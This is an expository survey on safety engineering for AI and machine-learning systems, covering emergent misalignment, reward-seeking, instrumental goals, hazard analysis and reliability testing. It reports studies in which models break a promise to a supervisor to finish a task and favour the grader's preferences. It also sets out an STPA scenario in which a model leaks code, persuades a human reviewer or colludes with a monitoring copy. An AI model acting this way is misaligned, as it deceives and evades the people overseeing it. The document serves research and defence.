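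Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School stresses in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) that commercial assistants do not behave this way by default. The risk falls mainly on organisations that fine-tune models or buy fine-tuned ones. The rate of harmful answers reached about 50% in some newer models, and it rose when a question's format resembled the training data. An affected model may still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to harmless questions, so a safety test made up of harmful requests could miss the change.

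In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that had grown stronger. The one with the most influence was a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer.

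If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning strengthened a pattern that many tasks share, even though the examples all came from one task.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on the task without the side effect. They varied the learning schedule, hoping training would settle on different weights. None of the strong runs both fit the narrow data as well as the original and behaved better in general. This makes the side effect look less like an accident of the random seed, although they tested only one narrow task.

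Other results make the phenomenon look less simple. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again, so the apparent resistance had come from the difference in length, a superficial feature of the data.

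The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they score the change as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

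The score is the amount a model worsened divided by the amount it could have worsened. A model that went from deceiving in 60% of cases to 80% would score 0.5. Averaged over all the data and behaviours, the scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched.

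Their most useful result for an assessor is that a short, fixed list of questions can miss a real change in unrequested behaviour. After training on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of zero on the usual eight-question test, yet their discrimination had risen by an average of 0.18 on the scale above. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues list explanations based on personas, on the intention that the data imply, and on the training process itself, and note that nobody has tested them against each other under the same conditions.

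### Goals that differ from the intended one

A model can give hostile answers without pursuing a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered networks that do pursue one. They distinguish what people have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. People have optimised bottle caps to keep water in a bottle, but a bottle cap does not search for ways to keep it there. Image classifiers generally do not search either. A network that compares possible plans and picks the ones that score well on some internal standard has a goal in a stronger sense. No programmer writes that standard down, and the network ends up with whatever standard led to good results during training.

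Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things earn the same reward in every maze, so training cannot favour one over the other. If someone later puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may find its way skilfully to the red objects.

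The reward was correct in this example, because the designers did want the agent to reach doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the learned goal to the training objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the objective to what people want, which is closer to the familiar problem of getting a requirement right. The agent's skill adds to the danger because it keeps planning competently towards the wrong place, whereas a detector that fails to recognise someone is no longer useful at that moment.

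In 2019 this was mostly speculation about future systems, but experiments have since produced simple cases. One agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned instead to run to the right through each level, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

### Reward-seeking

The maze's designers could have painted some doors blue. Varying the training tasks like this does not work if a model learns to aim for whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call such a model a reward-seeker. New training tasks come with a grader too, so a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on them. It may behave exactly like a model that aims to do what its developers intend.

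To tell the two apart, they changed what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The second copy read the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. Each copy will write in the style it thinks users like if it follows users, or in the style it thinks the grader likes if it follows the grader.

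The documents had to mention both parties. In early trials where they mentioned only one, models tended to assume that everybody shared that party's preference, so the researchers could not tell whom the models were trying to please. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

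They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

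| Version of o3 | Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done.

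This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a strategy nobody requested, but only in a limited range of cases. On two of the main sets of coding tasks, the trend was weak or mixed, and the researchers do not know why. They also tested different versions of o3 from the one OpenAI released. Some models recognise such experiments as tests and adjust their answers, which makes these measurements harder to trust.

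For an assessor, the 9% is as troubling as the 87%. Someone who saw only how the late version behaved under a grader that rewards honesty would conclude that it usually keeps promises, but this would hold only as long as the model predicted that honesty would be rewarded.

### Whether instrumental goals are failures

Breaking the promise was a means to an end. AI researchers use "instrumental goals" for intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, that would help with many different final goals. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that people should expect such aims in advanced AI systems and manage them, instead of treating them as failures to eliminate.

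The argument starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, but wood has no tendency to become a bed. People give a bed its purpose, and that purpose requires certain features, such as being stable and roughly level. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity, meaning that something is necessary if a certain end is to be achieved. Fourie applies the idea to AI. If training rewards long-term planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for its task even though nobody asked for it.

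Fourie allows that other unrequested aims arise by accident. Aristotle's example is two men who go to the market for their own reasons and meet by chance, when one owes the other money. Similarly, training data, a user's request and the surrounding software can combine in ways no designer foresaw. On this account, engineers can't remove aims of either sort as they would software bugs, "because they are not bugs". Fourie proposes limiting what a system can do and shortening the period over which it plans.

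The promise experiment fits the first half of this account well. The model could not finish the task without the forbidden tool, so it had to break its promise to achieve that end, and no part of the model had to malfunction. The late version also broke far fewer promises when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which supports Fourie's advice to pay attention to the ends that people impose.

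But an aim that would help with many goals may not be necessary for any particular one. A bed has to be level, but a system that books flights does not have to acquire more computing power, even if more would help. Engineers may be able to remove an unnecessary aim and keep the system useful. The account also derives the means from the end that people impose, but a network may have learned a different end, as the maze agent shows. An engineer who worked out everything necessary for reaching a door would not predict a detour to a red object. Fourie recognises that people may impose conflicting ends at different levels, but does not explain how to find out which end a network has learned.

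Emergent misalignment fits less well. A model does not need to praise the enslavement of humans to write insecure code, so this behaviour would have to count as an accident. Fourie says nobody can eliminate all such accidents because nobody can foresee every combination of causes. That is true of any complicated product, but engineers still eliminate particular accidents once they know about them. In this case, training on secure code avoided the problem.

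Safety engineers would also question the choice between managing a hazard and eliminating it. The makers of a cutting machine put a cover over the blade and a brake on the motor, but they should first ask whether the machine could do its job without a blade. Fourie's suggestion of shorter planning periods might similarly remove a hazard, since a system that plans only a few minutes ahead may have no use for more resources. Calling a tendency structural explains why it keeps coming back, but engineers still have to find out in each case whether they can design it out.

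### Unrequested behaviour in ordinary software

Someone might object that ordinary programs often do unrequested things too. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included a routine from the older Ariane 4 that had no purpose on the new rocket after lift-off but kept running. A value related to the rocket's sideways speed became too large for the space the program allowed for it, and both guidance computers shut down. People had written every line of the software, and structural coverage would not necessarily have helped, because tests could run the routine without using a large enough value.

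The reply is right that software written by people can still have dangerous behaviours that no requirement specifies. Goodloe attributes aviation's good record to small amounts of safety-critical software, simple designs, very expensive verification, and backups such as hardware interlocks and pilots. A large commercial program written without these precautions may contain many behaviours that nobody has catalogued, and in that respect it resembles a neural network more than it resembles the interlock.

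Conventional software and trained networks differ in how people can deal with the extra behaviour once they know about it. Within seven weeks, the Ariane inquiry had identified the routine, the value that overflowed and the reason the routine was there. Engineers could switch the routine off after lift-off without affecting how the rocket steered. Developers who find that a fine-tuned model gives hostile answers can train it on harmless examples, and its answers may improve quickly. But retraining can disturb the model's other abilities, so they have to check those again.

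Much of a general-purpose language model's unrequested behaviour is also what customers pay for. For example, no requirement may cover explaining a tax form, and a developer that removed every ability without a requirement would have little left to sell. The interlock's engineers can treat any unexplained line of code as suspect, but a language model's developer has to decide which of the model's many unrequested abilities are dangerous, and can look only for dangers that someone has thought of.

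## Failure models and hazard analysis

Safety engineers have methods for identifying hazards before anyone encounters them. The engineer goes through a system in a fixed order and asks the same questions at each step, so that finding hazards depends less on luck. Most of these methods are based on a common account of how things go wrong, which a trained network only partly fits.

### Fault, error and failure

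*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) traces failures back through errors to faults. A failure happens when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

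The typo in the thrust-reverser program, `left_wheel_fast` instead of `right_wheel_fast` in the last bracket, is a fault that has no effect on most landings. When an aircraft touches down on its right leg with only the right wheel turning, `on_ground` evaluates to false (the error) and the reversers stay locked (the failure). For the aircraft as a whole, the interlock's failure is a new fault, which may lead to a longer landing and perhaps an overrun.

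Engineers can break this chain by preventing the slip, by finding it through testing and removing it, or by adding something that catches the wrong value before it reaches the valve.

When the crosswalk detector gives a probability of 0.2 to a woman crossing between two junctions, two of the links are easy to identify. The output of 0.2 is the error, and the car not braking is the failure. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) points out that an error does not always lead to a failure. A car can miss a person in one image and still stop in time.

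The fault is much harder to identify. The processor multiplied correctly, and every weight has the value that training gave it. The fault may be in the training set, where only 5% of the pedestrians were away from crosswalks, or in the requirement, if nobody wrote down that people also cross elsewhere. Salay and colleagues look for faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. Burton instead describes an insufficiency in the model that certain inputs expose, and that may come from the data or the architecture.

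*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes two statistical sources of error in learning: bias, which comes from wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm, and variance, which comes from sensitivity to small changes in the training data. Reliance on stripes fits neither description well, because the algorithm worked as it should on the images it had, and a slightly different sample of images from the same city centres would probably have produced the same reliance.

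All these answers fit the definition by Avizienis and colleagues, because a fault is whatever investigators judge the cause to be. In practice, investigators tend to stop tracing causes at a point where somebody could have acted differently. For the interlock, that point is one word in one line of code, and correcting the word removes the fault. For the detector, it is a choice that shaped millions of weights at once. Engineers who blame the training images have probably found the right remedy, but they still can't say what else the network learned from those images.

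Avizienis and colleagues also recognise that a system can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. People may recognise such a fault only from its consequences, so they can dispute whether the system failed at all. Uber's software in the Tempe crash is an example, because it could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian.

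### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. It offers little help when every part of a car works as built and the car still hits someone. Its companion standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, published in June 2022), explains in its introduction that a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously without any of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. The introduction says this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

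The new standard's central term is functional insufficiency. ISO divides this into insufficiencies of specification, where the makers asked for the wrong thing or left something out, and performance insufficiencies, where the system cannot do what they asked. A triggering condition is a feature of a situation that exposes the insufficiency. The crosswalk detector's reliance on stripes is a performance insufficiency, and a pedestrian with no stripes nearby is a triggering condition. If the requirements mentioned only people on crosswalks, the detector also has an insufficiency of specification.

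Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, separate triggering conditions from the conditions that turn a mistake into an injury. The colour of an obstacle may affect whether the camera system finds it, but not how hard the car hits it. A wet road reduces friction and lengthens the braking distance without changing what the camera records. The presence of the obstacle is a condition of both kinds. An investigator who confused the two kinds might blame rain for a missed detection that would also have happened in dry weather.

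ISO distinguishes functional insufficiencies from systematic faults, though it concedes that the former could be interpreted as a kind of the latter. The committee separates them because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. ISO 21448 drops that assumption, so engineers have to ask whether the function would be safe if the car performed it exactly as intended. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 keeps the ideas of risk and safety from ISO 26262, its parent standard.

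The assumption was never quite true of older equipment either. For example, an interlock can keep an aircraft's thrust reversers locked during a crosswind landing. But the interlock's designers could find that gap by thinking about landings, while a detector's makers have to think about both streets and what the network might be responding to in them.

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four areas, according to whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. In the 2019 version, which *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) summarises, engineers try to shrink the two unsafe areas by first discovering unknown dangers and then dealing with the known ones. For example, if a pedestrian detector misses people away from crosswalks and the engineers don't know this, the situation is in the unknown unsafe area. A test drive that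 reveals the failure moves it to the known unsafe area, and better training or a second sensor may then make it safe.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned component that brakes for pedestrians, describes several points at which engineers judge the remaining risk. If the risk is too high at any point, they change the function, update the requirements and start again. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks on the system.

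This makes the missed pedestrian part of the safety argument, which is a real advance, but it doesn't provide a way to find the next such failure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima complain that the standard suggests searching a system's architecture for insufficiencies but gives no concrete method. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO is reviewing it.

### Failure modes, guide words and fault trees

Engineers already had several methods for such searches. Four of the best known differ in where they start and when they require knowledge of the design.

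| Method | What it takes in | What it yields | Step that needs knowledge of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts | The ways each part can fail, with effects and causes | Listing the parts and explaining why each would fail |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A statement of intended behaviour and a set of guide words | Departures from that behaviour, with consequences and causes | Finding the causes |
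| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event | The combinations of smaller events that would produce it, and its probability if those events have rates | Breaking each event down into its causes |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Losses to avoid and a map of who or what controls what | Unsafe commands, and scenarios that would lead to them | Drawing the map and explaining the scenarios |

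An engineer doing an FMEA on the interlock writes down that a landing-gear switch can stick open or stick closed. If it sticks open, the reversers stay locked on the ground. If it sticks closed, only the other switch blocks the valve in flight. The engineer then adds causes, such as corrosion or ice, and a remedy for each.

The same worksheet suits the car's camera, cables and processor, and the network can have a row too. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* lists the types of error the network can make: missing a person, reporting one who isn't there, misjudging size or position, giving an unreliable confidence, and taking too long. The effects are no harder to work out than they were for the switch. The column for causes is harder to fill in, because nothing in the network corrodes. Giving every neuron its own row would not help, since no engineer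 could say what happens to the car when one neuron among thousands gives a low value.

A fault in either a network or a program can only make some output wrong, so Salay and colleagues thought in 2017 that failure analysis was the same for both. But with a program, unlike a network, a programmer can usually trace a wrong output to the line that produced it and see which other inputs that line affects.

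Burton adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) by listing types of insufficiency in place of broken parts. The engineer lists likely causes, such as a change in the surroundings since the company collected its data, and asks what could stop each one during development or in use. This makes the worksheet usable again, but its entries are problems common to any network. A particular network's reliance on stripes would appear only if someone had already thought of it.

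HAZOP came from the chemical industry. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each thing a plant should do: no flow, more pressure, less heat. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply the words to a car that should brake for a stationary vehicle ahead. "No" gives a loss of braking and "less" gives braking that is too weak, and either can end in a collision with that vehicle. "More" gives braking so hard that the car behind may run into the braking car.

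Applying the words to the detector's output gives "no detection", "more people than are there" and "a box around less of a person than is visible". The team can do this without knowing the network's weights, so HAZOP is the easiest of the four to carry over. But the team gets only "no detection", not "no detection away from stripes". In a chemical plant, the team would next ask why there might be no flow, and could use a drawing of the pipes to identify possible causes, such as a closed valve or a blocked filter. The detector's engineers have no similar drawing that would lead them to consider stripes.

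A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as the car hitting a pedestrian without braking, and works down to its possible causes. The brakes might fail, the computer might crash, or the detector might miss the person in six images in a row. If any one of these is enough to cause the accident, engineers join them with an OR gate and, when the events are rare, add their probabilities to get an approximate total. If an accident requires two events together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities, provided that the events are independent.

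Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, examines a camera system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network finds the sign in the images. Pilots also look out for the signs themselves, so an earlier safety assessment rated the loss of the warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The assessors used a fault tree and assumptions about flight length and the number of signs per flight to derive a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for the component that contains the network.

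Aviation engineers have traditionally given such numbers only to hardware. A probability of failure looks odd for a network with fixed weights, because it gives the same answer to the same image every time. Pai's answer is that the chance lies in which images turn up. If Pr(x) is the probability of meeting image x, then

Pr(failure) = the sum of Pr(x) over every image x that the network gets wrong

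By this definition, the crosswalk detector fails on about 5% of pedestrians in a city where 5% cross away from crosswalks, and on about half in a city where half do, with the same weights. Pai calls this insufficient performance, to distinguish it from the random failure of a part. This failure rate can go into a fault tree next to that of a switch, but it describes the network and its surroundings together.

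The airport system bases its decision on 12 images. If one detection were enough to raise the alarm and misses in different images were independent, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit, because 0.49¹² is just under 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the network instead missed some signs in all 12 images and always found the rest, it could miss only 0.02% of signs and still meet the limit. Requiring more detections to raise the alarm would lower the 49% figure, but an engineer would still need to know how misses are correlated across images.

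Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore build fault trees out of patterns of error over time, such as the total time a detector loses an obstacle as the car approaches it. They start with a dangerous behaviour of the car, work backwards to the error patterns that would cause it, and set a limit on how often those patterns may occur. This requires a detailed model of the car, the road and the braking system, but no model of the network's interior. The tree stops at the network's output, whereas a tree for the interlock would continue down to ice in a switch.

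### Two detectors instead of one

An AND gate suggests an obvious improvement, which is to fit a second detector and brake if either one reports a pedestrian. Suppose each misses 1 person in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same person is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

The second factor is 1 in 1,000 only if the detectors are independent.

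| Share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses | People both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% (an identical copy) | 1 in 1,000 |

Consider two detectors that each miss one person in 1,000. If the second misses half of the people the first misses, the pair misses 500 times as many people as it would if the misses were independent, and half as many as a single detector. If the second misses only 1% of the people the first misses, the pair still misses ten times as many as it would if the misses were independent. An engineer who knew only the two separate miss rates could not tell these cases apart.

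Avizienis and colleagues explain that redundancy relies on faults arising and becoming active independently in each channel. Identical channels can meet that condition for hardware wear but not for systematic faults. To handle systematic faults, engineers need channels with separate designs, an approach called design diversity.

Separate designs were less independent than people had hoped. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs were harder to handle than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

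Two networks may have more in common than those programs did, because they often learn from the same data. A second crosswalk detector with a different random start would probably rely on stripes too. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random seeds, and all of them did badly on pixelated images.

Language models show a similar overlap. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure is not comparable to the shares in the table, since it counts only questions that both models got wrong. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These results suggest that a company that checks one model's answers with another is getting less protection than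 it might think.

Adding a different kind of sensor is probably safer than adding a second network on the same camera. Darkness does not affect radar, for instance. But engineers choose a good second component by knowing what makes the first one fail. The interlock's designers can work out that ice might hold both switches closed, and fit another type of sensor on one leg. The makers of two detectors have to measure how often both miss the same person. If the first detector misses 1,000 people out of a million, they can run the second on those 1,000 and count how many it finds. The count is informative only about the kinds of people and streets in the test.

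### Control instead of component failure

Fault trees and FMEA encourage engineers to think of accidents as the result of parts failing. Leveson later became the leading critic of that view and developed STPA with John Thomas. Engineers using STPA treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

For the car, the analysts would first name a loss, the death of a pedestrian, and a hazard that can lead to it, such as the car being too close to someone to stop. They would then map who or what controls what. The driver can brake or switch the system off, a controller commands the brakes, the detector sends its output to the controller, and the company sends updates and receives accident reports.

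They then take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. The command to brake might not come when someone is in the road. It might come on an empty road with another car close behind, come too late, or stop too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each case. The controller might have wrong information about the road because the detector output 0.2. The driver might be looking elsewhere after reading in the manual that the car brakes for pedestrians. The company's accident reports might leave out where people were crossing, so nobody there notices a pattern.

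The first scenario ends at the network's output, as the HAZOP did, but the other two suggest remedies that need no knowledge of the weights. The company can rewrite the manual and record where people were crossing. In Tempe, Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving and relied on a safety driver, who was looking at a phone. Prosecutors later charged the driver. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats the driver as one part of a larger system that failed, and cites long-standing research showing that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of what is happening when they aren't in control.

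In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a language model that works as a research assistant inside an AI company. The company cannot be sure the model is trustworthy and wants to prevent it from leaking confidential code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement, in which software monitors the model and a person reviews suspicious work. Mylius mapped the arrangement and went through its commands one by one, including the command to shut the model down.

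Mylius developed four scenarios in detail. In the first, the security team notices an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because managers want a project finished. In the second, a software bug stops a command from clearing the model's memory, and nothing checks whether the command worked. In the third, the model persuades the human reviewer to approve something suspicious. In the fourth, it carries information from one task to the next in a way its overseers had not considered. Only the memory bug is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The delayed shutdown comes from a conflict between goals, which an FMEA of the software would probably miss.

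The problem of the two detectors also arises here, because one of the monitors is a second copy of the model under suspicion. Mylius notes that the copy might collude with the first, and even without collusion it would tend to have the same blind spots. The other monitor is a model that the company trusts more, but it is weaker, so the company has to give up some ability to get independence.

In this demonstration on an invented deployment, Mylius found causes that the earlier sketch had not made explicit, though that sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. No second team analysed the same arrangement without STPA, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the method and how much from a careful analyst. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and recommends a trial on a real system. The best evidence that the method is useful comes from ordinary software.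 In a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, had they been discovered earlier, could have been fixed in time to probably prevent at least four major incidents.

STPA also depends on a list of the commands each controller can give. The interlock has one, to release the valve, but a language model with a browser and file access can do a great many things through those two channels. Mylius sensibly keeps the list finite by treating file requests as a single command and analyzing how it could go wrong. The analyst then has to imagine clever misuses of a file, and the method's four questions offer only general guidance.

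### Whether established methods transfer

One view is that general-purpose models are beyond what hazard analysis can handle. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives some of the best reasons for this view, though Khlaaf's conclusion is less sweeping. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, when current general-purpose models included GPT-3 and the first version of Claude.

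Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI because engineers developed them for random hardware failures. An AI system's failures are systematic, and measuring them as random does not reveal the design problems that cause them. Rigorous development, the usual remedy for systematic failures in software, is also less informative for a network, because the design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

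The objection to fault trees goes a little too far. Khlaaf is right that neither method would uncover why the network misses a sign, but engineers can use Pai's tree to work out how many misses the aircraft can tolerate, and they need that number before they can judge any test.

Khlaaf also argues that the risks of a general-purpose model are too numerous to assess without a statement of where and how people will use it. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving and assessing each application separately. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody expects them to certify vehicles in general. Khlaaf recommends switching to established methods for analyzing whole systems, including STPA, rather than developing new methods from scratch.

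Kroll and colleagues blame the opposite mistake, the assumption that machine learning was an entirely new kind of software engineering. They write that this led to "widespread abandonment" of requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and recording what a system must do. They argue that systems without AI behave strangely too. On one Space Shuttle mission, for example, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules read the same sensors differently.

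Their most persuasive example is a model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted it to identify the sickest people but trained it to predict the cost of each person's treatment. Black patients have lower healthcare costs than equally sick white patients, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice that choosing cost concealed it. Someone applying the HAZOP guide word "less" to the assumption that cost reflects need might have asked, before anyone trained a network, who receives less care than they need.

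The charge of abandonment fits companies that build frontier models better than it fits some other developers. Mylius found that these companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. The charge plainly does not apply to the car and aviation engineers who wrote ISO 21448 and Pai's fault tree.

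Khlaaf makes a related complaint about the word "alignment", which AI researchers use for making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf says this is a requirement in engineering terms. Even if a company shows that its model behaves as intended, safety engineers still have to ask what harm the model could do while meeting its requirements. ISO 21448 added this question for cars.

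Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they treat a network's unexpected behaviour as one more engineering surprise. Some models gave hostile answers after being fine-tuned on insecure code. A HAZOP team could have listed "hostile answer" as a deviation, but it is hard to see what would have led them to list "fine-tuning on programming tasks" as a cause, since no plan of the model connected the two. After the shuttle fault, engineers could examine the circuit and explain the odd readings from simple physics, whereas researchers are still arguing about why the fine-tuned models changed.

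Kroll and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They leave open whether STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, will be as useful for AI, and whether its tools need changing for systems that people specify by example. They also worry that a company might treat a completed analysis as proof that its system is safe.

The established methods still mostly work when a model has a narrow use. A hospital that summarises records with a language model can list the ways a summary might go wrong, such as omitting an allergy, inventing one or including a detail from another patient's file. It can then trace how each error would affect a patient and decide who should check for it. A developer that sells the same model to everyone cannot complete the list of intended behaviours that a HAZOP starts from, but it can begin with the losses it most wants to prevent and the controls it operates itself, as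 Mylius did. In both cases, the model might give a wrong output for reasons the analysts cannot see in its design, so they have to test how often it does.

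## What testing can show without knowledge of the design

Engineers can work out from a hazard analysis how often a component can be allowed to fail. If they can't read its structure, they have to run it many times to find out how often it actually fails. The lower the allowed failure rate, the longer this testing takes. At the highest integrity level, a single unit might have to run without failure for hundreds of thousands of years.

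### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails dangerously with probability p in each trial, where a trial is one encounter with a pedestrian. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers who want to show that p is below some limit choose n so that a detector exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

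(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a limit of 1 failure in 100 encounters, the exact formula gives 299 trials and the approximation gives 300. If the detector passes them all, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 encounter in 100. This means that a detector worse than the limit would have passed at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% chance of being good enough, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

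If the detector fails once during the test, the engineers need about 4.7/p trials in total to make the same claim.

For a function that works continuously, a trial can be an hour of operation. To support a limit of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a unit has to run for about 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the guidance in IEC 61508 that applies the same reasoning to each safety integrity level (SIL), using the strictest failure rate in each level's band. The table below gives that table's figures for 95% confidence and adds the time one unit would need.

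| Level | Function needed rarely: uses without failure | Function needed often or all the time: hours without failure | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 |

A large fleet could finish sooner. A million cars driven an hour a day would accumulate 300 million hours in 300 days. But if the detector controlled the brakes, the public would be taking part in the test. Carmakers can avoid this by running the detector in shadow mode, where it records what it would have done without controlling the car.

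### A limit on all software

Researchers had already identified this problem in conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

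Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at an experimental program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similarly diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. The ratio of total testing time to the estimated average time between failures rose from 22 at the 40th failure to 70 at the 130th. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

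They also calculated what someone with no prior opinion of a program should conclude if it runs for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Anyone confident that it will last a million hours must base nearly all of that confidence on something other than the test.

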